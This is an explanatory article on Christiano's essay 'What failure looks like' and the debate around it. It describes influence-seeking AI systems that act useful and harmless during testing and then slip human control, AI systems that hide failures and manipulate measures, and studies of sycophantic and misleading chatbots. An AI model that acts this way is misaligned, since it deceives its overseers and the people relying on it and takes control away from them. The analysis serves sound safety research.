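# "What Failure Looks Like": Paul Christiano's 2019 Two-Part Story of AI Catastrophe

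## What is the 2019 story, and what does it assume?

In March 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano published *What failure looks like*, a short essay on how advanced AI could end human control over the future. He posted it on LessWrong, a discussion site where many people worried about AI risk publish, and on its more technical sister site, the AI Alignment Forum. Christiano had finished a doctorate in 2017 in learning theory, the mathematics of what machines can learn from data. By 2019 he was at OpenAI researching alignment, roughly the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what people want, and he later ran the company's language model alignment team.

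In Christiano's story, people willingly deploy a great many AI systems because they are useful, and gradually lose control over a period of years. He thought failure would probably not match the usual picture of AI catastrophe, in which one powerful and malicious system takes its makers by surprise and quickly gains a decisive advantage over the rest of humanity. Sam Clarke studied the essay during a fellowship at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (2020), Clarke rated it among the most comprehensive pictures of failure in a world where AI improves without sudden jumps, but found it thin on some important details. Much of the later argument has been about filling in those details.

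### The story in brief

In Part I, companies, police forces, legislators and investors hand more and more of their work to machine learning systems, which are very good at improving numbers such as profit or the public's reported sense of security. For a while this looks like success, and people do get richer. But the numbers are only proxies for what people care about, and the two diverge. Profit increasingly comes from manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Reports of safety improve because police systems hide failures and suppress complaints. People notice and fix some of these problems, until the fixes become too complicated for humans to reason about. Human intentions gradually lose influence over where society goes, and there may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper".

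In Part II, training has also produced some systems that seek influence. While people can still replace them, the best way for such systems to gain influence is to be useful and look harmless, so they do well in tests and get more responsibility. Now and then one fails badly (an automated company takes the money and runs, say), and people deal with it. Eventually society depends on automation so heavily that it could not recover from many systems failing at once. Then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster sets off a few failures, which spread, and the influence-seeking systems no longer gain anything by cooperating. Afterwards they are still running, and people probably cannot get rid of them. Christiano calls this "going out with a bang", although he allows for a quieter version in which military leaders issue an order and nothing obeys it.

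Christiano expects the two processes to interact, with Part II starting in a world that Part I has already weakened. He uses "influence" broadly. Some early readers took it to mean sway over people's opinions, but he replied in the comments that control of the military was a central example of what he had in mind.

### Policies, proxies and alignment

Both halves of the story depend on how machine learning works. Developers train a system to behave as they want, whereas in ordinary software a programmer writes down what the program should do. They start with a network that contains a very large number of adjustable values. Each setting of those values gives a policy, which is a rule for choosing what to do based on what the system observes. The developers also supply a training objective, which scores how well a policy has done. A typical training procedure runs the current policy on many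 examples, calculates which small changes to the values would have raised the score, makes those changes and repeats. When the policy scores well enough, the developers deploy it.

Christiano describes this as a search over policies. The developers decide what earns a high score but not how a policy earns it, and they mostly cannot tell how by looking inside the policy. Two policies that behave identically throughout training get the same score, even if they would behave very differently elsewhere, and Part II depends on this.

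Part I depends more on what goes into the score. A city may want to reduce crime but measure it by counting reports. That count is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. It falls when there are fewer burglaries, but also when victims stop calling the police. Clarke explains that developers rely on proxies because training takes a lot of feedback, and feedback on easily measured things is much easier to collect in bulk. Asking people to rate the results does not obviously solve the problem, because a system trained on human ratings may learn to do whatever raters will rate highly, which is another proxy.

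Intent alignment is the essay's central concept. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano defined an intent-aligned AI system as one that is trying to do what its operator wants it to do. The definition doesn't cover how good the system is at doing it. An assistant who buys apples for an employer who prefers oranges is still aligned in this sense if the assistant was trying to buy what the employer likes. An intent-aligned system can therefore make serious mistakes. It can also do serious harm if its operator wants harm done.

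Alignment can fail in two ways. In outer misalignment, the training objective rewards the wrong thing. If a city rewards a system for reducing crime reports, it gets a system that reduces crime reports, whether or not crime falls. In inner misalignment, the trained system pursues a goal other than the training objective. Such a system could score well even on a perfect measure of public safety because scoring well keeps it in operation.

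Part I is mostly a story of outer misalignment and Part II mostly one of inner misalignment, but the correspondence is rough, and Christiano uses neither term in the essay. He writes that there is no clean line between a proxy that has broken down completely and a system that was never pursuing the proxy. In a 2021 exchange with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, in the comments under Ngo's *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non agentic AI*, he agreed that people get what they measure in Part I but not in Part II. He added that he expected the real world to be a mish-mash of the two.

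### What the story takes for granted

Christiano presents his two problems as the most important ones if people fail to solve intent alignment, but he wrote in the comments that his median expectation was for people to solve it well enough to avoid catastrophe. When the computer scientist Wei Dai offered several further scenarios, Christiano agreed that AI would bring many risks and said he was only trying to clarify what happens if intent alignment goes unsolved.

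He also assumes that people deploy AI reasonably broadly before things go wrong, which he says becomes less likely the faster AI progresses. With a fast enough takeoff, he would expect something closer to the stereotypical AI catastrophe, with the same basic problems occurring inside one AI lab instead of across the world.

The story also seems to assume, without saying so, that AI is responsible for a very large fraction of the economy. Clarke explains in a footnote that he infers this from one of Christiano's comments and from the work AI systems do in the story (running corporations, enforcing the law, shaping legislation). The inference looks right, because if people could still do this work without the systems, they could switch them off when the trouble started and stop both failures early.

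Clarke also points out that people must have made a fair amount of progress on alignment before anyone could deploy such systems across society. They can build powerful systems that pursue easily measured goals, but not yet ones that pursue goals that are hard to measure. Part I therefore assumes partial success on alignment. This fits with what Christiano said in the comments, where he thought that if people failed, they would most likely still solve enough of the problem to avoid the most overt disasters, at least for a good while.

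The story also depends on developers building AI by trying many things and keeping what works. Christiano accepted in the comments that advanced AI need not be better at measurable goals than at other goals, but he was describing what he thought was most likely to go wrong in practice. He claims that Part II depends less on how AI is built. He writes that its worry applies wherever people create large numbers of patterns capable of sophisticated reasoning, whether inside one computer or across an economy of interacting agents.

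*What failure looks like* doesn't give odds. Christiano writes "I don't know" about how often training would produce influence-seeking policies, though he calls it very plausible that they would appear by default. He also says that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be highly unlikely. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an interview from later in 2019, he discussed a probability of about 10%, but only for the narrow kind of failure where people try to build an AI that does what they want and end up with one that isn't even trying to. He acknowledged that many people who care about AI risk would put it higher.

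### Earlier versions of the ideas

Christiano says in the essay that none of its concerns are novel, and some of them go back to his own earlier writing. In *Why might the future be good?* (Christiano, February 2013), he asked what natural selection would favour in the very long run. He argued that it would favour patience, although many people assume it would favour selfishness. Someone who hopes to fill the universe with happy people and someone who hopes to fill it with copies of themselves both have reason to survive, gather resources and stop rivals from taking everything. So once people or machines can plan far ahead and pass their values on intact, selection favours whoever cares most about the distant future, whatever their long-term values are.

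In 2013 this was grounds for optimism. Christiano thought that people's long-term values were mostly altruistic, and guessed that a future built on everyone's values would be perhaps 10 times worse than one built on his own, but probably not 1,000 times worse. A commenter under *Why might the future be good?* asked why anyone should expect humans to get their values into such machines in time. Christiano conceded that values could change in important ways during a transition to machine intelligence, and that he had not addressed this. The 2019 story describes that transition going badly. Its second half reuses the old premise that a wide variety of goals give a system reason to seek influence, and nothing guarantees that those goals are human ones.

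The other forerunner is "optimization daemons", which Christiano names in the essay's introduction as the general phenomenon behind Part II. The term goes back to an article on Arbital, a site for explanations of mathematics and AI alignment. LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* dates the article to around 2016. Arbital's *Optimization daemons* uses the term for an optimizer that forms inside another system under heavy optimization pressure. Humans are the standard example, because natural selection optimized for reproduction but produced creatures that also pursue many other goals. Researchers now usually say "mesa-optimization", which Alignment Forum's *Mesa-Optimization* defines as the situation where a learned model is itself an optimizer.

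Christiano described a small version of Part II in *Open question* (2018), an informal post about whether the simplest circuits could contain daemons. He imagined a user searching for an algorithm that had predicted well in the past, then relying on it in future. The search might find a daemon that predicts well only because it has worked out that good predictors survive. Under different conditions, it might start issuing "predictions" that serve its own goals at the user's expense. Christiano did not know whether this was a real problem. Part II has the same structure, but a whole society relies on AI for many useful jobs, not just prediction.

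### Capable agents in both parts

Christiano meant both parts of the story to involve capable agents. Many readers mistakenly thought Part I was about narrow tools, such as recommendation algorithms that just increase a metric, and that agents appeared only in Part II.

Part I is easy to misread as a story about less capable systems, because Christiano waits until Part II to mention systems that understand the world in detail and adapt their behaviour to reach goals. In Part I he writes about reasoning "honed by trial-and-error", which sounds much less intelligent. Ben Pace sharpened the contrast in July 2020, when he summarised the essay and its comment thread for LessWrong. He called the first half failure by loss of control and the second failure by enemy action, and he mentioned agents only in the second. One commenter disliked "enemy action" because the systems don't hate people, and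 preferred Christiano's own word, "influence-seeking". Pace replied that agency felt like a core part of that half of the story.

Clarke later posted a correction under the summary and admitted to having made the same mistake. Ngo had made it too, in his 2021 post *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non agentic AI*, which attacked Part I on the narrow reading. He doubted that simple metric-chasing systems could manage extortion or large-scale deception against people who were actively resisting. Christiano replied in the comments that he had not said anything about narrowness or agency. Ngo then asked whether Part I was also about systems with a detailed understanding of the world, and Christiano said yes. He explained that it is people who use trial and error, choosing systems by trying them out because they don't understand what is going on inside, while the system itself understands what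 it is doing. Ngo withdrew his full endorsement of that section of his post and removed it from another copy.

Ngo had also asked about Facebook's newsfeed, which he thought steered the world weakly towards political polarisation. Christiano did not accept this as even a small case of what he feared. He thought the newsfeed steers the future towards polarisation about as much as a toaster steers it towards more toast, because making either one better at its job would not make it better at planning for that outcome. The harms of today's recommendation algorithms are therefore weaker evidence for or against Part I than they first appear.

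On Clarke's corrected reading, AI systems gain control of humanity's future in both parts, but they carry different goals from training into the wider world. In Part I the goal is something like "produce high scores", and in Part II it is influence. Ngo still questioned why the systems in Part I would pursue high scores, since a system that understands the world so well could presumably learn a goal that is hard to measure. Christiano called this the key point and admitted that his essay had glossed over it.

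## How could measurable targets take control away from people?

Part I of Christiano's story starts from the difference between persuading someone and helping them decide. *What failure looks like* describes two ways a campaign could get Bob to vote for Alice. The campaign can try many ways of persuading him and do more of whatever works, or it can build a good model of his behavior and search for actions that the model predicts will win his vote. Both methods suit any goal that is easy to measure over a short time, because each attempt gives a clear result that can improve the next one.

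Helping Bob decide whether to vote for Alice is a different sort of task, because nobody can measure whether his vote would help create the kind of society he wants. The results take years to arrive, and Bob never finds out what the other candidate would have done. An adviser could ask Bob to rate how helpful the advice was, but he might rate a flatterer highly too. Christiano concludes that trial and error won't work for this task. The adviser has to understand why its advice should lead to a good outcome, and needs the same understanding to know what to learn from new data.

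He also says it is easier to raise someone's reported life satisfaction than to help them live a good life, easier to make them feel certain than to increase their knowledge, and easier to increase their wealth on paper than their effective control over resources.

Christiano expects machine learning systems to widen the existing gap between easy and hard goals, because they can try a huge number of strategies and search through far more possible actions than a person could. At present, people steer society partly by thinking and talking about the future they want. Christiano fears that this will become less and less effective compared with strategies found by such a search, much as a sincere conversation might do less to persuade Bob than a well-tested campaign.

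### From four proxies to a loss of control

People would not hand over control on purpose. Of Christiano's four proxies, those for companies and police forces are the most familiar, but the examples of investors and legislators better explain how people lose control.

In Christiano's scenario, investors own shares in increasingly profitable companies, and some try to use their profits to change the world. Eventually their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have had an effect, so they are rich on paper but control very little. Legislators may come to optimise laws to look as if they address real problems. In the end, that means undermining people's ability to perceive problems at all and giving them convincing stories about where the world is going.

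If a company cheats its customers today, investors can sell their shares and voters can demand a stricter regulator. Both responses fail if investors don't know how companies use their money and voters don't know what is happening to them. Separate measurement problems could add up to a loss of control in this way.

### Goodhart's law

The underlying problem is well known in economics and social science, usually as Goodhart's law. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone relies on them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

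- **Regressional:** the proxy equals the goal plus some random error. An option with a very high score probably has a high true value, but it has probably had a lucky error as well. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact measure can avoid this.
- **Extremal:** selecting for very high scores leads into conditions where the old relationship no longer holds. A formula that links measured wind speed to damage, for example, will go wrong in storms that are too strong for the instruments.
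- **Causal:** the person who uses the measure changes the relationship by intervening. Someone who builds many windmills in a windy area may slow the wind there. A teacher who simply alters the grades raises the measure without teaching anybody anything.
- **Adversarial:** somebody else, with different goals, knows which measure is in use and takes advantage of it. The usual example is the cobra effect. British officials in colonial India supposedly offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

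The variants differ a lot in how much damage they do. The regressional one is everywhere, but it is fairly harmless on its own, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a city is choosing between plans to reduce crime. The plans' true values follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve centred on 0 with about two thirds of the plans between −1 and 1. The city tests each plan and gets a score equal to its true value plus an independent error drawn from the same distribution. The city adopts the plan with the highest score.

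If the city chooses from 10 plans, the winner will on average score about 2.2 and have a true value of about 1.1. If it chooses from 1,000, the winner will on average score about 4.6 and have a true value of about 2.3. The true value is half the score because value and error vary by the same amount and so contribute equally to a high score. With more plans, the gap between score and true value roughly doubles, so the city will be more disappointed, but it will also get a better plan. Searching harder therefore still helps when the measure's errors are random.

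The result changes if one plan in 100, whatever its merits, contains a trick that fools the test and adds 20 points to its score. A set of 10 plans probably includes none of these, but a set of 1,000 includes about ten, and one of them will almost certainly win. The winner's true value averages only about 1.1, because the city has in effect chosen the best of ten plans instead of the best of 1,000.

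### When cheating becomes cheaper than real improvement

Christiano's police example works like the cobra effect, and a second made-up illustration shows when it turns harmful. A police force has 100 units of effort available, in a city that would have 1,000 crimes if the police did nothing. Each unit put into prevention stops 4 crimes. Victims report every crime unless the police discourage them. The city rewards the force for a low number of reports, so the force puts all its effort into prevention, which leaves 600 crimes, all of them reported.

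Then somebody finds a way to suppress 8 reports per unit of effort, perhaps by making complaint forms so tedious that victims give up. The force can now lower the count by moving all its effort into suppression. Reported crime falls from 600 to 200, while actual crime rises from 600 to 1,000.

The city rewarded low numbers of reports throughout, and it got real prevention as long as that was the easiest way to keep reports low. If a unit of effort could suppress only 3 reports, a force that switched from prevention to suppression would end up with 700 reports instead of 600, so it would have no reason to switch. At 4 reports per unit, the two methods give the same number. At 4.1, switching lowers reports from 600 to 590, so anyone watching them would see a slight improvement, even though actual crime rises by 400.

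Part I requires imperfect measures and powerful optimisation, but manipulating the measures must also come to take less effort than real improvement across much of society. AI could instead make real improvement the easier of the two. If a unit of effort could either prevent 9 crimes or suppress 8 reports, honest policing would produce the lowest count of reported crimes.

In other writing, about AI systems that learn from human ratings of what their sensors record, Christiano gave a reason to expect manipulation to prevail eventually. He argued that what a sensor shows is far less constrained than what the world is like, so a capable enough system should find it easier to produce a result that looks good than one that is good. This is plausible as a general tendency, but how capable a system must be before faking becomes easier presumably differs a lot between fields. A company would struggle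 to fake a bridge that stays up, but a company selling financial advice could more easily make bad advice look good.

### Patching, and patching by trial and error

People can respond by making manipulation harder, which Christiano expects to work for a while. In the police illustration, the city might survey residents about crimes they never reported. If a unit of effort then suppresses only 3 reports instead of 8, the police go back to prevention and actual crime returns to 600.

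In the comments under his essay, Christiano discussed AI systems that do whatever they predict will lead to videos that people rate as acceptable. Such a system might in principle tamper with the camera, but he thought most plausible routes to tampering pass through stages with hints of corruption, which even a weaker AI could recognise and penalise. The harder problem arises without any tampering. In his scenario, the videos still look fine after things have gone badly wrong, and seeing the problem would require understanding facts too complicated for humans.

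At that point, people can no longer work out by reasoning which restrictions would help, so they use trial and error for this too. They try many restrictions and keep the ones that seem to work, which requires a measure of whether a restriction works. Suppose the city tries different police rules and keeps whichever ones lead to the fewest unreported crimes in its survey. The police could lower that number by preventing crime, or by learning which residents the surveyors tend to call. A bigger survey over a longer period would be a better proxy, though still an imperfect one. Christiano adds that large-scale attempts at repair eventually meet opposition from millions of systems pursuing simple goals. For example, a police system that scores well by suppressing reports would score worse if the survey succeeded in finding unreported crimes.

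This is the least developed step in Part I. Christiano gives no argument that checking must fall behind manipulation when people also have AI to help them check. His police example doesn't settle the question, since better technology could help either side.

### Is this an old problem, or a temporary one?

Tobias Baumann, who researches how to prevent large-scale suffering in the future, commented under the essay that humans also optimise for what is easy to measure, especially in organisations. If machine learning systems cannot pursue goals that are hard to measure, he argued, that is a limitation of current methods, and a system with general intelligence should be able to overcome it. He concluded that these are perennial issues, which might become better or worse with advanced AI.

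Christiano didn't dispute that advanced AI could in principle pursue hard goals, but replied that "ML" mostly refers to a few particular technologies. They either try a lot of things and do more of what works, or consider a lot of things and do the one they predict will work. Both methods require some way of telling what works. He added that, in a real sense, getting past this requires solving alignment. That seems like a good answer to the claim that the problem is temporary. A more intelligent system would better understand what people want from the police, but this wouldn't in itself make it pursue what they want over a low number of complaints.

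Another commenter suggested that developers could avoid the problem by trying many different measurements to see which generalise best, or by choosing the actions that do well on the widest variety of measurements. This could help if the measurements have independent errors. In the illustration with 1,000 crime plans, averaging four such tests would raise the winner's true value from about 2.3 to about 2.9. But if all four tests depend on the impressions of the same residents, a plan that misleads the residents will pass all of them.

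Baumann seems right that the problem is old, and the essay describes machine learning as amplifying institutional forces that already favour easily measured goals. The disagreement is about whether AI will reduce the effort needed for manipulation faster than it reduces the effort needed for real improvement and checking. Part I is likely if it does, but neither Baumann nor Christiano offered evidence on whether it will.

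### Why single out ease of measurement?

In December 2019 a LessWrong user called Grue_Slinky published a longer critique. Grue_Slinky argued from history that people tend to notice when a new tool is solving the wrong problem, and also asked why Christiano had singled out this weakness of machine learning. Deep learning, which is machine learning with large neural networks, also needed huge amounts of data. A country's GDP is easy to measure, but economists have at most a few hundred data points on it, so someone could predict that AI would speed up microeconomics more than macroeconomics. Deep learning also seemed weak at learning about cause and effect. Grue_Slinky suspected that one could write a similar list of possible failures for any such limitation.

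One commenter replied that deep learning would probably overcome the other limitations in time. The commenter also expected systems to learn to do what people mean, but thought this was the part most likely to fail. They expected scarce data to matter less because of self-supervised learning, in which a system learns from raw material such as text without anyone labelling it. The prediction about data has held up well, since language models that learn this way can now do many tasks from a few examples or a plain instruction.

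A stronger reason to treat measurement separately is that a system that exploits a faulty measure does better on that measure, so its owners see a success and their competitors have a reason to copy them. Missing data and mistakes about cause and effect, by contrast, usually make a system do worse on whatever measure its owners are watching, which gives them a reason to fix it or stop using it.

Grue_Slinky also complained that ease of measurement is too broad a category to help anyone focus on a particular failure. That criticism is still partly fair, since Christiano's examples of possible failures range from theft and extortion to a false sense of security.

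### Social media feeds

Grue_Slinky also questioned the lack of evidence for Part I. If it is gradual, some sign of it should have appeared well before AI became very advanced, and companies had already deployed a lot of machine learning by the end of the 2010s. One reply pointed to concerns about bias, arguing that nobody can measure how "fair" a classifier (a system that sorts people or things into categories) is. This is weak evidence because it shows that people care about things that are hard to measure, but not that optimisation has made those things worse. Better evidence would be a case where a score rose while the thing it was meant to measure got worse.

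Another reader offered such a case from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard textbook on AI. Russell argued that a social media algorithm that maximises clicks can get more of them by making its users' political views more extreme, because people with extreme views are more predictable and readily consume extreme content. Russell even said that such an algorithm had destroyed the EU, NATO and democracy. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, reportedly responded that Facebook had changed this a while ago.

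Experimental results are more mixed. According to Bocconi University, researchers working with Meta switched off the algorithm for some Facebook users around the 2020 US election and detected no change in their political views. But Springer Nature's news release *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* explains that such studies could not determine whether earlier exposure to the algorithm had already affected users.

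Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, therefore tested the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off. In 2023 they recruited nearly 5,000 active American users of X, formerly Twitter, and randomly assigned them either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. People who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one engaged more with the platform, and their opinions became more conservative. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation and immigration, and 5.5 points more likely to think that the investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable.

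Switching people the other way, from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one, had little effect. According to the University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, this is because users kept following the accounts they had started following while the algorithm was on.

This supports part of what Russell said. A feed that raises engagement can also change people's opinions, and switching it off does not simply change them back. The experiment gives less support to the claim about extremism, since *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* found no effect on which party people identified with or on hostility between supporters of different parties (affective polarisation). It also doesn't show that the algorithm gained engagement *by* changing opinions. According to Nature Asia, the algorithm showed people more posts from conservatives and activists and demoted traditional news outlets.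 Those posts could have been more engaging in themselves, with the change in opinions as a side effect. That would fit Christiano's view that a newsfeed doesn't plan its political effects.

### Persuading Bob, tested

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment close to Christiano's example about Bob. They had 76,977 UK adults each talk to one of 19 language models, which was instructed to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position before and after the conversation. The researchers compared these ratings with those of a control group and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

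In one experiment, the researchers combined trial and error with prediction, much as the campaign does in Christiano's example. They used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot generated at least 12 replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect. With two of Meta's Llama models, this method raised persuasion by 2.32 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. The smaller Llama model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching that of a much larger commercial model. The method added only about 0.6 points to the persuasive effect of the commercial models.

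Personal information about someone like Bob made little difference. Giving the models details such as a participant's age, politics and initial reasons added less than half a point on average. Packing the conversation with factual claims worked best, but the models that made the most claims also tended to get more of them wrong. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would shift opinions by 15.9 points, with 29.7% of its claims inaccurate, compared with averages of 9.4 points and 16.0% across everything they tested.

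Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence that lying does not in itself make a model more persuasive. When they told the larger Llama model to use made-up information, it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive. Falsehood seems to have been a by-product that nobody was selecting against, rather than an easier way to get the result, like the one in the police illustration. This is a milder problem, because a developer who also selected for accuracy might not lose much persuasion.

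A month after talking to one of the models, participants still showed between 36% and 42% of the original change in opinion. But they were paid to take part, and Hackenburg and colleagues are unsure how many people would choose to have long political conversations with an AI. A change of opinion also doesn't mean that someone was misled, since 81% of the claims were rated accurate in the checks.

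### Flattering chatbots

A chatbot trained on people's ratings of its answers can earn approval through sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or flattery. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 language models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than humans did, on average. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had decided that all of these posters had, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

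Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Those who talked to a flattering chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right than those who talked to a critical one, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. Participants still rated the flattering chatbot's answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions, according to a 2025 preprint of the research.

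A company that trained its chatbot on those ratings would make it more flattering and its advice worse, which is the pattern Part I describes. The size of the preference is harder to judge because the researchers had instructed the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Participants may have preferred flattery to a scolding without preferring it to balanced advice. The study also recorded what people said they would do about the conflict, not what they did.

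In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain work. They looked for conversations that might leave a user with distorted beliefs, with value judgements that weren't really their own, or with actions that went against their values. In some, Claude confirmed a user's belief that people were secretly persecuting them. In others, it wrote a user's romantic messages word for word, including the emojis and how many hours to wait before sending. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

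The ratings are more relevant to Part I. In a separate sample of over 500,000 rated interactions, users gave a thumbs-up more often to those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind than to the average interaction. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which developers use during training to predict the answers people would prefer. Its makers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it still sometimes scored the riskier reply higher.

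Some users realised that something had gone wrong, and several expressed regret after sending messages that Claude had drafted, with phrases like "it wasn't me". But most of those who had adopted false beliefs with Claude's encouragement kept believing them. People who don't know that a chatbot has misled them have no reason to give it a thumbs-down, so collecting more ratings of the same kind wouldn't fix the problem. Users choose which conversations to rate, so this sample may differ from ordinary use. Sharma and colleagues could also rarely see what people did after a conversation ended, so they mostly measured the potential for harm.

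### Training for sales, votes and engagement

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models on a proxy, the approval of a simulated audience, and then checked whether the models stayed honest. They used two small models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. They told the models to remain truthful and had them write two versions of each message. Another language model, playing 20 different customers, voters or users, said which version each preferred and why. El and Zou then trained the writer on the winning version and, in the method that worked best on average, also trained it to predict the audience's reasons. A separate AI model compared each message with the original information and flagged false claims.

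The table gives results for the method that included the audience's reasons. A model that training had not improved would win 50% of its contests against the untrained version.

| Task | Model | Contests won after training | Messages with false claims, before | Messages with false claims, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales pitches | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
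| Campaign statements | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Campaign statements | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media posts | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media posts | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

El and Zou's summary reports 188.6% more disinformation on social media, which is Qwen's increase from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%. Most of the other increases are much smaller. Llama's social media posts became more accurate with training while also winning more contests, so pursuing the proxy does not always make a model less honest. One of the false claims was that a Garmin watch case was made of soft silicone, when the product description hadn't mentioned silicone.

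At least for sales, the improvement on the proxy carried over from the simulated audience to real people. When El and Zou showed people pairs of pitches from Llama, one written before training and one after, people preferred the later one in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%.

The false claims were easy to find with an automated check. A company could add that check to the training objective, the sort of patch Christiano expects to work for a while. El and Zou did not try this, so it is unknown whether the models would have become more honest or learned to write misleading pitches that the check missed.

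## Why would people not notice and change course?

Grue_Slinky gave a historical example of people noticing a new tool's mistakes. George Dantzig, a US military mathematician, invented the simplex algorithm in the late 1940s. It finds the best mix of things when their drawbacks and benefits add up, as they roughly do when someone chooses foods to meet a list of nutritional requirements. Dantzig collected data on foods and told his wife he would eat whatever diet the algorithm produced on an IBM 701 computer. The first diet included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig took vinegar off the list of foods, and the next diet included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he gave up and chose a common-sense diet.

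Grue_Slinky thought people typically try a new method on everything, find out where it doesn't work and stop using it there, usually without doing much harm. For example, people mostly used computers for the problems they wanted to solve and went on valuing everything else, although someone in 1950 might have worried that computers would make people forget about love, honour and justice because nobody could reduce them to arithmetic.

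Dantzig had two advantages that people in Part I might lack. He could see that the diet was absurd without trying it, whereas a fall in reported crimes looks like good news. He could also ignore the computer's advice without losing anything. One commenter replied to Grue_Slinky that early algorithms only made recommendations, while the systems in Part I act on their own and could do unexpected things before anyone realises.

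Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had another reason for optimism. He somewhat expected people to solve Part I by default, because the story seems to assume that human reasoning won't improve. As AI improves, people could use it to reason better, which Christiano had been working towards.

Carl Shulman, who researches the long-term effects of AI, doubted that the world could stay in the state Part I describes. In a comment on Christiano's essay, he argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI, and would largely reverse problems like Facebook's pursuit of clicks. If they had already lost the power to do this, he thought, they would eventually lose nearly all control. He could imagine one kind of exception, in which the United States and China fall to their own AI systems while Japan's AI assistants and robot army stay under human control.

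The commenter SoerenMind agreed that the world would eventually reach one extreme or the other, but questioned whether half-aligned systems would help, since they might aim at the wrong thing when asked to solve alignment. The plan would most plausibly work if the systems produced solutions that people could check, but in that case people would probably find it fairly easy to supervise AI anyway. SoerenMind thought this was possible, but worried more about the cases where it isn't. The reasoning seems right to me, because an alignment method that passes every available test can still fail years later, so checking one may be as hard as checking political advice to Bob.

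Christiano expected the decline to take little calendar time. He wrote in the comments that Part I covers the last moments when people could still have avoided disaster, and that this period might look very brief to an onlooker. If there is a Dyson sphere (a structure that captures most of a star's energy) in 2050, he said, it's not clear that anyone will care what happened in 2048 and 2049.

### What would delay a correction

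In his interview with AXRP, Christiano gave two reasons why people would struggle to take work back from AI systems. First, there may be no other way to do the work as efficiently, which would make opting out a hard coordination problem. Second, people may be unsure whether things are going well. Clarke expanded this kind of reasoning into five mechanisms of lock-in: competition, regulatory capture, genuine ambiguity, dependency with a loss of skills, and opposition from the AI systems.

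Competition can keep people from changing course even when they understand the problem. If a police chief stops using a system that suppresses complaints, the department's reported crime goes up and the chief's career suffers. Christiano expects the same between countries. Some states may sharply slow their use of AI, but they then fall behind economically and militarily.

Clarke's real example was predictive policing. Departments with tight budgets meet their crime targets more easily with cheap, biased algorithms than by hiring people to think about fairness. Shah questioned whether this was a mistake, since people might on reflection prefer a biased algorithm with lower crime and costs to biased humans with higher crime and costs. Clarke accepted the point, but added that choosing the algorithm now could entrench it, which would matter more once such systems were more capable.

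Regulatory capture is another cause of delay. A chief executive whose profits depend on an AI system has a reason to lobby against restrictions on it. Clarke notes that Facebook spent $17 million lobbying the US government in 2019, while regulators were trying to introduce new rules.

The third mechanism, ambiguity, is more specific to Part I, because the AI systems are improving the numbers that people would use to judge them. Anyone who thinks society is doing well can point to incomes, health statistics and reported safety, while critics may have only a vague sense that something is wrong. Clarke adds that misinformation could make this worse by dividing the attention of people trying to understand the problem, even if it convinces nobody.

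Expertise may also become scarcer. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano said that people who deploy AI systems today often have to understand the field quite well, but that AI is likely to take over this work too. Fewer people would then know what the numbers don't measure.

None of these three mechanisms makes correction impossible. Companies can lose a political fight, and countries can agree on rules that remove the penalty for acting alone.

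### What could make the loss permanent

To explain dependency, Clarke imagines research showing that electricity will eventually make the future worse. People would look for ways to modify the grid, and some would try to discredit the research, but they would be unlikely to give up electricity. Even if giving it up were the best choice, doing so would destabilise society and could raise the risk of war.

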